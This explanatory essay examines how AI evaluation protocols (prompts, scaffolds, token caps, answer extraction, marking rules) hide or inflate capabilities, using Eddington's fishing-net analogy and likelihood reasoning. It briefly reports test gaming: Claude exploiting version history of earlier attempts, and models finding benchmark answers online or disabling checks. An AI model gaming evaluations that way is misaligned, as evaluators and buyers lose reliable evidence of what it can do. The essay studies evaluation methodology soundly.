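# How the design of an AI evaluation selects which capabilities appear, and how to separate the test's effect from the capability

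## What an AI capability test consists of

An AI capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence model can do. An evaluator gives the model a set of tasks, such as mathematics problems, exam questions or software bugs to fix, and marks the replies. A benchmark is a set of tasks, with a marking method, that many evaluators reuse. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and businesses compare the scores when they choose one. Government institutes run evaluations to learn whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack.

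Readers usually see the result of a capability test as a single number, such as 60%. That number depends on many decisions about which questions to ask, how to word them, how long the model may work and which answers to accept. Evaluators make these decisions differently. In January 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards institute NIST, described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". Readers therefore have reason to ask how much of a 60% score is due to the model and how much to the test procedure.

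The *protocol* is everything in an evaluation except the model: the individual questions or tasks (*items*), the text that accompanies them, the software, the computing limits and the marking rule. The *score* is the number a model gets under one protocol. A *capability* is what the model can do, as distinct from what it did under that protocol. Definitions of capability differ, but this rough one is enough for now. For example, a pupil who knows the answer but loses the exam paper still has the ability, despite getting no mark for it.

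Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks and wrote the score of a model *m* as a chain of functions, each working on the output of the one inside it:

$$S(m) = A(E(I(m, P(D))))$$

*D* is the set of items, *P* is the prompt (the text given to the model with an item), *I* is the process that generates the reply, *E* extracts and marks the answer, and *A* averages the marks into a score. The model appears once in this expression, while the evaluator makes choices at all five stages.

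### One problem on its way to a mark

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 100 mathematics problems, and the model can solve 80 of them. On 10 of those 80, a limit on reply length cuts the solution off before the answer appears. On another 10, the software that extracts the answer misreads it. The evaluator sees only the score, which is 60.

The choice of questions affects which abilities a test can show. If an evaluator includes only mathematics problems with numerical answers so that software can mark them, the test leaves out proofs. A model that writes excellent proofs gets no credit for them, and the score doesn't reveal the omission. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network with ten members including the United States, Japan and the European Union, warns that automated marking pushes evaluators towards whatever a machine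 can score easily. A test can also focus too narrowly on recall. When Berriche and colleagues sorted questions into recall of knowledge and analysis, recall made up more than 95% of the questions in four of their eight benchmarks. Questions can also make a model appear to have an ability it lacks. If a problem was on the web when the developer collected training text, the model may reproduce a solution that it could not have worked out. The research group Epoch AI gives this warning about MATH Level 5, a mathematics benchmark that it runs.

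Next the evaluator puts the problem into a prompt. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares how four software libraries present the same multiple-choice science questions, from a benchmark called GPQA-Diamond. One adds "Let's think step by step", two require the last line to follow a fixed format, and another asks only for the letter of the chosen option. The libraries also differ in temperature, a setting that controls how random the replies are. These differences may have little effect. Epoch AI tried several prompts and temperatures with one model and got averages from 74% to 80%, a range that chance could explain on a benchmark of 198 questions. But a small mistake in a prompt can prevent a model from giving a valid answer. In the benchmark CyberMetric, the formatting instructions contained a literal placeholder, and Berriche and colleagues found that it caused this problem in four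 of the ten models they tested. Gemma-4, for example, copied the placeholder instead of answering. All four gave valid replies once the placeholder was removed. A prompt can also inflate a score if the evaluator tries many wordings on the same 100 problems and reports the best result.

The prompt reaches the model through a *scaffold*, the software around the model that gives it tools, manages what it sees and decides when it stops. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) uses "scaffold" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the loop that runs the model, but notes that many products call the whole thing a harness. Here "scaffold" covers both. For problem 37, the main choice is whether the model may run computer code. If it can't, it may make a mistake in a long calculation that it could easily have programmed. If it can,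 the score measures the model and the tool together. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes the same point about all tests of agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps. On one coding benchmark for agents, changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's result by up to 11%, according to Epoch AI. A scaffold can also give the model access to information left over from earlier attempts. In some of its internal tests, Anthropic saw its model Claude gain an unfair advantage by looking through the version history of those attempts.

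Evaluators also cap the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) a model can produce, to control cost. Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes what happens when an evaluator copies a cap from a test of older models. The model reaches the cap while still reasoning, so it gives no answer and the attempt gets zero. Ten of the 80 solutions in the example end this way.

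A cap on reply length can lower a model's measured accuracy. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which raising the cap from 256 to 1,024 tokens improved the result on 197 of 512 items and worsened none. In a separate comparison, going from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens improved none of 1,319 answers and made one worse, so 1,024 was enough in that setting. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) found that between 3% and 25% of GPT-5's replies on a binary addition task hit the token limit, depending on how the numbers were written. Excluding those replies instead of marking them wrong would have raised accuracy by up to 58 percentage points at some problem sizes, but the model's overall grade on the task would have stayed the same.

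In the cybersecurity audit, the benchmark SecEval allowed five tokens per answer, but the service that hosted GPT-5.4 rejected any request for fewer than 16, so every request failed. The model still scored 0.3% because the marking software found matching letters in the error messages. With 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%.

For agents, the limits may cover time, money or the number of messages. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes Inspect, a widely used program for running evaluations. According to AISI's *Setting Limits*, Inspect still scores an item that hits a limit, nearly always as incorrect. Generous limits can instead make a model look more capable than it is. Some evaluators allow several attempts and count an item as solved if any attempt succeeds. This is sensible for code that the user can check by running it. But on a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that guesses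 at random ten times will choose the right answer at least once on about 94% of the items.

Last, software extracts the answer and marks it. Suppose the answer to problem 37 is 1,250, and the model, replying in German, correctly writes it as 1.250 because German uses a point to separate thousands. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) examines an extractor for a multilingual arithmetic benchmark that treats every point as a decimal point. Such a program would read the answer as one and a quarter and mark it wrong. How often extraction fails depends on the model and the benchmark. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that pattern-matching software failed to find an answer in 0.1% of one Llama-3 model's replies on the science benchmark ARC Challenge, and in 25.2% of the same model's replies on GPQA. For a small EuroLLM model on ARC Challenge, the figure was 97.6%.

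Whether this counts as an error is debatable. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) marks answers as wrong when its extractor cannot recover them, on the ground that following format instructions is partly an ability. This is fair when the user's own software will need the format, but weaker when the evaluator reports a result about mathematics. Berriche and colleagues found that none of their eight benchmarks was intended to measure format compliance.

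Marking rules can also make a score far too high. In one part of the benchmark CTI-Bench, only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 answers were readable. Both were right, and the rule excluded unreadable answers, so the model scored 100%. Counting all 1,000 answers gives 0.2%. When the auditors repaired the protocol, the model scored 70.9%.

### Noise and selection effects

Run the test on the 100 problems again tomorrow and the score may come out at 58 or 63. Part of this variation is random, because a language model can give different replies to the same prompt. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, divides the randomness in two:

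total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Prediction variance comes from the different replies a model gives to the same question. Data variance comes from the choice of questions, because another 100 problems of the same kind would have been a little easier or harder. Averaging over repeated runs reduces prediction variance, but reducing data variance requires more problems. A score of 60% on 100 problems has a standard error (the usual measure of chance variation) of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 4.9 percentage points. With 10,000 problems, it is about half a point.

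Neither remedy recovers the 20 lost solutions. If the evaluator keeps the same cap and extractor, and they spoil the same share of solutions, the score on 10,000 problems will still be close to 60, which is 20 points too low, and the evaluator will be more confident in it. This is a *selection effect*, a feature of the results that arises because the procedure lets some things be observed and not others. The physicist Arthur Eddington used the example of a fishing net, whose mesh determines the size of the smallest fish in the catch.

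Epoch AI ran the model Yi-34B-Chat 16 times on GPQA-Diamond, and it averaged 15%, below the 25% expected from guessing at random among four options. The model often failed to put its answer in the required form, and did so in the same way run after run. In the cybersecurity audit, the researchers applied a common protocol to all the benchmarks and compared the new ranking of the ten models with the old one. They then redrew the questions at random 5,000 times to test whether chance could explain the changes. Every move of three places or more kept its direction in at least 97.7% of the draws.

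Whether a test setting adds noise or has a selection effect depends partly on whether the evaluator varies it between runs. Wang counts prompt formatting and answer extraction among the possible sources of noise, which is correct when they vary from run to run. But most evaluators fix them, and a fixed choice affects the result every time. Varying them may not remove the effect completely. An average over five extractors will still be lower than the number of correct answers the model gave if all five miss some correct answers and none counts a wrong answer as correct.

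A cap on length removes the longest solutions, which tend to belong to the hardest problems, so the missing solutions are not a fair sample of the rest. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports this pattern for agents. Tasks that would take a skilled person longer need more compute, so a fixed budget runs out on the longest tasks first. Dropping the 20 spoiled replies from the count is therefore a poor fix. It gives 60 out of 80, or 75%, which is still below the true figure and applies to an easier set of problems.

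### When a score is too low, and when it is too high

When judging whether a model is dangerous, the serious mistake is to assume that a low score shows it lacks the capability. AISI's simulated network attack, The Last Ones, would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model that AISI tested completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded a failure, which a reader could have taken as evidence of safety.

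Evaluators try to avoid such mistakes through *elicitation*, which means using prompting, tools or further training to get a model to show an ability it has. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which these techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. In the example, elicitation could be as simple as raising the cap and asking for the answer in plain digits. But an evaluator who keeps adjusting the protocol until the score rises may be fitting it to the quirks of those 100 problems. NAAIMES therefore advises evaluators to adjust the protocol on one group of items and report results on another that they have not looked at.

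A score that is too high can mislead buyers. Suppose a second model solves only 50 of the 100 problems but copies 10 more answers from a file left on the test machine. It also scores 60, so a company might buy it expecting it to be as capable as the first model. NAAIMES describes how models inflate their scores in practice by finding benchmark answers online or disabling checks that their code would fail. Distorted rankings can mislead buyers too. When the cybersecurity audit standardised the protocol of the benchmark MMLU-CS, all four models that specialise in cybersecurity fell by three to seven places. The auditors concede that some of their standardising choices are contestable, so the new ranking may not be fully accurate either.

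For any evidence of this kind, we need to ask whether the protocol changed the result, whether it hid an ability the model has or supplied a success the model could not have earned, and whether those two effects can be told apart. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research results. A researcher then found that the grading rejected 96.12 where it expected 96.124991…, that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that chance made some results impossible to reproduce exactly. After repairs and a switch to a less restrictive scaffold, the model scored 95%. The protocol plainly changed the result, and the strict rounding hid correct work. The new scaffold may have removed an obstacle or done part of the job for the model. Anthropic gives one figure for all the changes, so the 53-point gain cannot be divided among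 them.

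## Eddington's fishing net and when a selected sample is still evidence

Arthur Eddington, a British astronomer, helped to confirm Einstein's prediction that the Sun bends starlight in 1919. He later became interested in how much of physics comes from nature and how much from the way physicists observe it. His 1938 Cambridge lectures on the question became a book, *The Philosophy of Physical Science* (1939), and the fishing net appears in its second chapter. Eddington went on to make claims about physics that most physicists rejected, but his reasoning about the net is sound, and it applies to any procedure that collects some things and misses others, including an AI evaluation.

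### The ichthyologist and the two onlookers

In Eddington's analogy, a scientist who studies fish casts a net into the sea and concludes from his catch that no sea creature is less than two inches long and that all sea creatures have gills. Both conclusions are true of the catch, and he expects them to stay true however often he fishes. The catch stands for the knowledge that makes up physical science, and the net for the senses and habits of thought that physicists use to obtain it. A blog post, *From The Philosophy of Physical Science by Arthur Stanley Eddington* (2013), reproduces the passage at length.

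An onlooker objects that the sea has plenty of creatures under two inches long, which the net can't catch. The ichthyologist dismisses the objection because his science deals only with what he can catch. In the wording given by MacTutor, an online archive on the history of mathematics, he says that "what my net can't catch isn't fish". He thinks anyone who talks about uncatchable fish is either guessing or claiming to know something that no observation could check.

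Eddington largely defends the ichthyologist. Eddington held that every piece of physical knowledge is a statement about what some specified procedure has shown or would show. For instance, saying that the Moon is 240,000 miles away is roughly saying how many times someone would have to lay down a yardstick to reach it. On this view, the onlooker is talking about everything that lives in the sea, but the ichthyologist's size law is only about the creatures his net can catch, and it is true of them.

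A more tactful onlooker has no interest in uncatchable fish and agrees that a law about catchable ones is important, at least to fishmongers. But this onlooker suggests that the ichthyologist could have found the law by examining the net and how he uses it. Eddington calls the objector a metaphysician and the tactful onlooker an epistemologist, someone who studies how people come to know things. He thinks physicists should listen to the epistemologist.

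The size law follows from the net. If anything under two inches slips through the mesh, no catch will contain a one-inch creature, whatever lives in the sea, so the ichthyologist could have worked out this law before leaving the harbour. He had to fish to learn the gills law, because a mesh sorts creatures by size, regardless of whether they have gills. If everything in the catch has gills, he has learned something about the sea, and the next catch could prove the law wrong.

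The story leaves out a check that the gills law needs, which is whether having gills is related to size. If creatures without gills tend to be small, the net will miss most of them, and gills will look more common than they are. A procedure that selects for one property also selects, to some extent, for any property correlated with it. The cap on reply length in the previous section has this effect because it mostly removes successes on hard problems.

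In his preface, Eddington calls his philosophy "selective subjectivism". It is selective because observation lets in only some knowledge, and subjective because the observer's equipment determines which. A result can be subjective in this sense and still be the same for everyone. Eddington distinguished the effects of an individual's position and motion from those of the senses and intellect that all human beings share. Comparing observers can reveal the individual effects but not the shared ones. Evaluators face a similar limit. By comparing results from several prompts, they can find out what effect the prompts have, but not the effect of a choice they have all made, such as asking only questions that a machine can mark.

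### Laws that follow from a procedure

Eddington said that the size law, and laws like it, were "of epistemological origin". The Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad explained the phrase in a review, *Sir Arthur Eddington's The Philosophy of Physical Science* (1940). A law about the results of an experiment has this origin if someone can infer it merely from the fact that the experiment follows a certain procedure. Nobody who carries out the procedure will find an exception to such a law, though the law doesn't apply in any situation where the procedure is impossible.

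Experiments can therefore show only that something is wrong. If the ichthyologist finds a one-inch fish in his net, he has either made a mistake in his reasoning or overlooked something about the net, such as seaweed blocking the mesh. Evaluators sometimes find such errors. Epoch AI recorded a score of 15% for Yi-34B-Chat on four-option questions, where random guessing should average 25%. Even complete ignorance of science could not explain a score that low, which instead resulted from the required answer format.

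Eddington's examples from physics look less like fishing. One is about the ether, a medium that nineteenth-century physicists believed light travelled through. No conceivable experiment could measure how fast a body moves relative to the ether. If physicists keep a symbol for that speed in their equations, they must write equations that hold whatever its value. This requirement limits the form the equations can take, and the limit looks like a law of nature. Eddington thought the equations of special relativity came from applying the requirement to the ether and to the idea of distant events happening at the same moment.

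Then he went much further. He believed that all the fundamental laws of nature "can be foreseen wholly from epistemological considerations". He said the same of the pure numbers that appear in those laws. One is the mass of the proton divided by the mass of the electron, about 1,840. Another is the inverse of the fine-structure constant, which measures the strength of electromagnetic forces and is about 137. As Kragh (2015), in *On Arthur Eddington's Theory of Everything*, recounts, Eddington's first derivation of this second number, in 1929, gave

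$$16 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 16 \times (16 - 1) = 136$$

Experiments kept giving a value close to 137, but Eddington at first refused to believe that the theory was wrong. He then found an argument for adding one, and kept to 137 for the rest of his life. He also calculated the number of protons and electrons in the universe as 2 × 136 × 2²⁵⁶, or about 3 × 10⁷⁹. Most physicists rejected the whole theory, partly because it gave them so little to test.

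### The objections of Broad and Stebbing

Broad accepted that some apparent laws of nature might be consequences of how people observe, but he insisted that this be shown separately for each law, by a derivation that someone competent had checked. His expert colleagues always told him not to trust Eddington's results, but Broad was convinced that none of them had studied the mathematics. He advised philosophers to be very cautious about accepting Eddington's detailed claims, and equally cautious about rejecting them. The same standard suits arguments about AI tests. A critic who dismisses a score has to show how the protocol affected that score, not just that protocols have distorted others.

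Broad also objected to the derivation of numbers. No valid argument reaches a particular number from premises that are all universal, so at least one premise must already contain a number. "Nets have holes" does not imply that the smallest fish in the catch will be two inches long, because that depends on the size of the mesh, which someone has to measure. Broad could think of one number, four, that Eddington might legitimately start from, because people locate an event by three dimensions of space and a date. In the multiple-choice example, the 25% comes from the four options. A critic who can't point to any such number in a test's design may be right about the direction of a distortion but can't say how large it is.

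A review in the journal *Blackfriars*, *Eddington, Physics and Philosophy*, found that Eddington had also treated facts learned from nature as facts about method. His derivations relied on relativity and quantum theory, which physicists had accepted because of experiments, including Michelson and Morley's work on the speed of light. His conclusions could therefore be no more certain than those experiments.

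People can easily make the same mistake about AI tests by treating a result as a consequence of the protocol alone. Whether a cap of 1,024 tokens will produce zeros on long problems also depends on how much the model writes, and a terser model might lose nothing. The five-token limit in the benchmark SecEval is a purer case of a protocol effect, because any model behind the same hosting service would have failed, whatever it knew about cybersecurity.

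The philosopher Susan Stebbing criticised Eddington's popular books in *Philosophy and the Physicists* (1937), before he published the story of the net. *The Philosopher Versus the Physicist*, a paper on their dispute, describes her view that physicists succeed by isolating some properties of things and studying only those. She argued that this gives them no authority to tell us what a chair really is. Eddington replied at a Cambridge meeting in November 1938 that a person concerned with the structure of a chair could hardly be unconcerned with the chair.

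Both have a point about the net. The creatures in the catch are real fish, and the ichthyologist has learned something about them. He may also decide to study only fish of that size. But he can't define fish that way, and the definition wouldn't help someone who needs to know whether small fish are there. An official who has to judge whether a model could carry out a cyberattack has the same problem. It wouldn't help the official if the test's designers had defined the ability as whatever their test detects.

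Stebbing also complained that Eddington used similes without saying where they stopped applying. The fishing net simile fails in at least one important way, because a net brings up fish as they were in the sea, while many experiments change what they measure.

### Selecting and manufacturing

Eddington discussed this problem in a later chapter, "Discovery or Manufacture?". Batten (2003) recalls in *Readers Elaborate on Fashion and Truth, Fact and Theory* that Eddington asks in the book whether Ernest Rutherford found the atomic nucleus or manufactured it. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Eddington, Neutrinos, and the Changing of Meaning by Context*, Eddington compares experimenters to Procrustes, a robber in Greek legend who stretched his guests or cut off their legs to make them fit his bed. An experimenter, he writes, accepts only statements that observation supports, but can ensure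 this either by showing that a false statement is false or by slightly changing the things themselves until the statement fits them.

The problem can arise without any dishonesty, although the blogger wondered whether Eddington was accusing experimenters of something close to fraud. Suppose the ichthyologist replaces his net with a machine that holds every fish but, without his knowledge, stretches the small ones to two inches as it lifts them out. Nothing in the new catch is under two inches, so it supports the same law as the old one, and the law is again a product of the procedure.

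But the net produces it by losing the small fish and leaving the others as they were, while the machine loses nothing and gives false lengths. The lengths in the catch might look the same either way, so to tell which device was at work, someone could tag and measure some fish beforehand. The device selects if tagged fish are missing from the catch, and manufactures false lengths if they are all there but have grown.

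AI evaluations can both select results and manufacture them. An evaluator who includes only problems with numerical answers is selecting, since this doesn't change the model's ability to write proofs. If the prompt gives away part of a solution, the evaluator is manufacturing a success that would not exist without the hint. Elicitation by further training is harder to classify because it changes the model, so the evaluator has to find out whether the training uncovered an ability or created one. The closest equivalent to tagging the fish is to run the test on models whose abilities the evaluator already knows.

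The two kinds of distortion also need different remedies. If a net loses small fish at a known rate, the ichthyologist can estimate how many there were. The stretching machine loses no fish, so to correct for it he would need to know how far it stretched each one. The calculations below deal with selection.

### Ten long fish

Eddington's net is perfectly selective because it never holds a fish under two inches. Many procedures are only partly selective, and for those we need probabilities. In *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence* (2009), the philosopher Elliott Sober discusses fishing using the law of likelihood. Under this law, an observation favours hypothesis A over hypothesis B if it is more probable under A than under B. The ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly the observation favours A.

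Suppose the ichthyologist catches ten fish from a large lake, and all ten are long. He is comparing two hypotheses:

- H1: all the fish in the lake are long.
- H2: half the fish in the lake are long.

If he ignores the net, he will treat the ten fish as a random sample. Under H1, ten long fish are certain. Under H2, each fish has a one-in-two chance of being long, so the probability that all ten are long is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. The evidence seems to favour H1 by 1,024 to 1.

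Now suppose he examines the net and finds that it can't hold short fish. Every fish he catches will be long whether H1 or H2 is true. The probability of the observation is 1 in both cases, so the ratio is 1 to 1. He can't learn from his ten fish which hypothesis is true, and catching ten thousand wouldn't help.

Finally, suppose the net holds short fish a tenth as often as long ones. Under H2 the lake has equal numbers of each, so for every 100 long fish in the net there will be about 10 short ones. A fish from the net is then long with probability 100/110, or 1/1.1. The ratio for ten fish is

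$$\frac{1}{(1/1.1)^{10}} = (1.1)^{10} \approx 2.6$$

The evidence still favours H1, but only by about 2.6 to 1. Someone who initially thought the two hypotheses were equally likely should now give H1 a probability of about 72%. If the fish had been a random sample, that probability would have been 99.9%.

The same calculation works for any net. If the net holds short fish at *r* times the rate of long ones, a catch of *n* long fish and no short ones favours H1 by (1 + *r*)ⁿ to 1.

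| How often the net holds short fish, compared with long ones | Support for H1 from ten long fish | Long fish needed for at least 1,000 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Equally often | 1,024 to 1 | 10 |
| Half as often | 58 to 1 | 18 |
| A tenth as often | 2.6 to 1 | 73 |
| A hundredth as often | 1.1 to 1 | 695 |
| Never | 1 to 1 | No number is enough |

So a larger sample can make up for a partly selective net, but not for a perfectly selective one. This differs slightly from the previous section's point that 10,000 problems don't correct for a bad extractor. There, a larger sample made the evaluator more confident in a wrong estimate, which would also happen here if the ichthyologist kept treating his catch as random.

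### Empty nets and missing fossils

Bostrom (2002), in *Anthropic Bias*, credits the fishing example to Eddington and uses it to introduce a special class of selection effects, which he calls *observation selection effects*. Here the data are filtered not only by the instrument but also by the requirement that somebody exist to observe them. For example, the fact that intelligent life evolved on Earth doesn't show that it evolves on most planets like Earth. However rare such life is, the beings who ask the question will find that it evolved on their own planet. Provided that intelligent life was likely to arise somewhere, the observation fits equally well whether such life is common or rare.

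Asking more observers wouldn't help. Bostrom imagines a telepathic survey of every intelligent species in the universe, in which they all report that life evolved on their planet. We would learn nothing from their answers about how easily life evolves, unless we also knew how many species replied and how many planets there are.

This exception also applies to fishing, where a catch from a selective net can still be evidence. Suppose that each time the ichthyologist casts his net, exactly one fish swims into it, and that short fish always escape while long ones never do. Under H1 every cast brings up a fish. Under H2 about half the casts come up empty. If he made ten casts and caught ten fish, the result was certain under H1 and had a probability of 1 in 1,024 under H2. The evidence therefore favors H1 by 1,024 to 1 again, even though the net can't hold a single short fish. All of this evidence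 comes from the absence of empty nets, since the lengths of the caught fish still add none. He loses it if he kept no record of empty nets. For the same reason, ten successful demonstrations of an AI model mean little until we know how many attempts there were.

Philosophers disagree about how far to take such reasoning. Sober's paper also discusses a puzzle in which a prisoner faces a firing squad and survives because every marksman misses. The prisoner could not have observed his own death. If that alone made his survival worthless as evidence, he would have no reason to suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose, yet most people think he has an excellent reason. One explanation is that he knew beforehand that the squad would fire, just as the ichthyologist knows how many times he cast the net. Whatever the right solution, the fact that we could not have seen anything else isn't enough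 by itself to discard an observation. We also have to ask what we knew about the attempts that might have left us with nothing to see.

Sober mainly discusses the saying that absence of evidence isn't evidence of absence. If finding a fossil halfway between two living species would support the idea that they share an ancestor, then by the law of likelihood, failing to find one counts against that idea, though often by a negligible amount. Suppose there was a 1% chance of finding such a fossil if the species share an ancestor, and no chance if they don't. Finding nothing then favours the idea that they don't share an ancestor by 1 to 0.99, or about 1.01 to 1.

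A failed capability test works in the same way. Suppose a test never passes a model that lacks the ability. If it passes only 10% of the models that have the ability, a model without the ability is about 1.1 times as likely to fail as a model with it. If it passes 95% of them, a model without the ability is 20 times as likely to fail. The two failures could look identical in a table of results, so an evaluator who reports a failure needs an estimate of how often a capable model would have passed.

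### Correcting for a net of known strength

If the ichthyologist knows how selective his net is, he can correct his evidence instead of only discounting it. Suppose his net holds short fish a tenth as often as long ones, and he catches 100 long fish and 10 short ones. Each short fish he catches represents ten times as many fish in the lake as each long one. He therefore multiplies the 10 by ten and estimates that long and short fish are equally common, although 91% of his catch is long.

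The correction is only as accurate as his estimate of the rate at which the net holds short fish. If the true rate is a twentieth, the 10 short fish stand for 200, and only a third of the fish in the lake are long. If the rate is a fifth, they stand for 50, and two-thirds are long. The correction also magnifies chance errors, so one extra short fish in the net adds ten to the estimate. If the net holds no short fish, the method fails because ten times zero is zero, and he needs another net.

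Sometimes researchers can recover the missing part of the sample instead. Bostrom gives an example from finance. The best long-run records of share prices come from the American and British exchanges, which happened to operate in stable countries. Wars and revolutions wiped out exchanges elsewhere, along with their records, so the surviving data probably make shares look safer than they were. Researchers have tried to estimate the bias by piecing together fragmentary records from other countries.

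If the ichthyologist doesn't know whether his net is selective, even a large catch can give him only weak evidence. Suppose he thinks there is an even chance that the net is random and an even chance that it can't hold short fish. The probability of catching only long fish is then 1 under H1 and at least one half under H2, because the net may be unable to hold any others. His evidence for H1 can never exceed 2 to 1, however many long fish he catches. If he examines the net, he will learn whether ten long fish favor H1 by 1,024 to 1 or are no evidence at all. This is a stronger case for the tactful onlooker's advice than the one Eddington made. Eddington presented examining the net as another way to reach a law that the ichthyologist already had, but when the net's selectivity is unknown, examining it may be the only way to find out how strong the evidence is.

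### Predicting the result from the procedure

Eddington's argument implies that a result is not evidence about the thing under study if someone who knew only the procedure could have predicted it. In that case, the procedure makes the result equally probable whichever hypothesis is true.

Something similar happened in the 1936 American presidential election. *Literary Digest* ran a huge postal poll and forecast a large win for the Republican, Alf Landon, but Franklin Roosevelt won by a landslide. The magazine had taken its addresses mainly from telephone books and car registrations, and many of Roosevelt's poorer supporters had neither a telephone nor a car. Unequal response rates added to the error. Bostrom notes that the pollster George Gallup called the election correctly with a sample about a thousandth of the size. Gallup also predicted the *Digest*'s forecast to within 1%, since he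 could treat it as a fact about the magazine's polling method.

High scores on AI tests sometimes fail Eddington's test. If a model gets ten guesses at each four-option question and needs only one to be correct, it can score about 94% by guessing at random each time. Anyone could calculate that figure before choosing a model, so a score of 94% under these rules is not evidence of knowledge. A perfect score on 100 such questions would be some evidence, since guessing would produce it only about once in 330 tests. With one attempt per question, guessing would average 25%, and a score of 94% would be overwhelming evidence that the model was not just guessing.

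Low scores can fail it as well. SecEval's five-token limit guaranteed a score near zero for models accessed through that hosting service. If a benchmark's makers keep only questions that certain models got wrong, those models' low scores result largely from that selection.

The prediction must meet the standards that Eddington's critics applied to him. It must not depend on facts about the model presented as facts about the test, which was the fault that *Blackfriars* found in his physics. If it is meant to explain the size of a score, it must contain a number taken from the test's design, as Broad required. It should also be made before the result is known, because a determined theorist can easily find an argument for a known number, as Eddington did when he changed 136 to 137.

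An evaluator can often check by experiment whether a score is evidence about an ability. For a high score, the evaluator can run the same procedure on a program that certainly lacks the ability, such as one that picks answers at random. If the program scores as well as the model, the score is no evidence that the model has the ability. For a low score, the evaluator can submit answers known to be correct, written as a capable model plausibly would write them. If the procedure marks those wrong too, the model's low score is no evidence that it lacks the ability.

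## What it means for a model to have a capability

An evaluator who checks a test on a program that certainly lacks an ability must already know roughly what having the ability involves. A program that guesses at random clearly lacks it, but it's harder to decide about a model that solves a problem only after seeing two similar ones, or only once in a hundred attempts. Some researchers treat a capability as something inside the model that a test may or may not bring out. Others define it as what the model would do if it tried, or as its average success across the conditions in which people use it.

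### Competence and performance

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished *competence*, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from *performance*, what the speaker does with it on a given occasion. Native English speakers sometimes say "I swimmed", and they lose track of sentences with too many nested clauses. They know the grammar, and these errors come from slips or limited memory. An English speaker who never learned Mandarin, however, can't follow a Mandarin sentence because they lack the knowledge.

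*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) argued that researchers should treat machines as psychologists already treat infants and animals. Infants drop toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they may just have poor control of their hands. Psychologists therefore put on puppet shows for them in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated. The infants stared longer at the floating objects, as if surprised.

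Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees that grow up among English speakers don't learn to speak, but this could be because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky, who lived with a human family. Nim learned some words and short phrases but not its syntax, which is better evidence of a missing ability than a failure to speak would have been.

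Firestone found both kinds of case in machine vision. Some image classifiers, which have to pick from a fixed list of labels, label patterns of visual noise as a crossword puzzle. No person would do this unprompted, but when Firestone and a colleague made people choose from such labels too, they agreed with the machine more often than chance. In another experiment, nine networks performed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, although they could learn to judge whether two shapes were touching. Firestone could find nothing unfair in the test that would explain this failure.

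The distinction is useful, but "knowledge" is an awkward word for what a language model has. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, avoid it by defining competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. Someone still has to specify which conditions are ideal, because a prompt that contains the answer would be ideal for getting a high score but would provide no evidence of the model's competence.

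### Masking and mimicry

Philosophers have had similar trouble defining fragility. The simplest definition is that an object is fragile if it would break when struck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes two well-known counterexamples. A glass wrapped in packing material wouldn't break if someone struck it, yet it still seems fragile. A styrofoam dish isn't fragile, but it would break when struck if someone nearby hated styrofoam and would tear the dish apart on hearing the sound.

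Packing a glass so that it doesn't break when struck *masks* its fragility. If someone who hates styrofoam tears up a styrofoam dish whenever it is struck, the dish *mimics* fragility. In an AI evaluation, masking means that the model has an ability but the protocol keeps it from showing. Mimicry means that the model lacks the ability but the protocol produces the success that would normally indicate it.

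Gibbons are a famous case of masking. They did badly in tests that required them to pull in food with a tool, and Scientific American's *Making the Case That Animals Are Impressively Smart* recounts that researchers therefore thought them backward. But gibbons have long, hook-like hands that suit them to swinging through trees and make it hard to pick up thin objects from a flat surface. In 1967 Benjamin Beck gave four gibbons problems in which they had to pull a string to get a piece of banana, and he raised the ends of the strings so that the gibbons could grasp them. All four solved the simplest problem, in about nine seconds on average, and the hardest, in which the correct pull first moved the food further away.

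Raising the strings removed a mask, but it didn't show how much the gibbons understood. When Beck laid out a string with no food tied to it, they pulled that in too. He thought they found string interesting in itself, but they may not have grasped that the string had to be attached to the food. An animal that pulls every string will get the banana in the simplest problem, so those successes could be mimicry. On the hardest problem, the gibbons nearly always pulled the wrong end first, so trial and error might explain their success.

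Clever Hans, a German horse of the early twentieth century, is the standard example of mimicry. He seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was watching his questioner, who unknowingly changed posture slightly when the taps reached the right number. Hans failed when he couldn't see the questioner, or when the questioner didn't know the answer. He was good at reading people, and his audiences mistook this for skill at arithmetic.

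Masking also occurs with language models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of whether a model can keep track of another person's false belief. A base model, which has learned to predict text but not to follow instructions, may be unable to reply in the format the test requires. But the probabilities it assigns to different continuations may show that it can tell the right answer from the wrong one.

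### Two errors in judging machines

Millière and Rathkopf think that AI researchers watch for mimicry much more carefully than for masking. They describe two errors that result from judging models by human standards.

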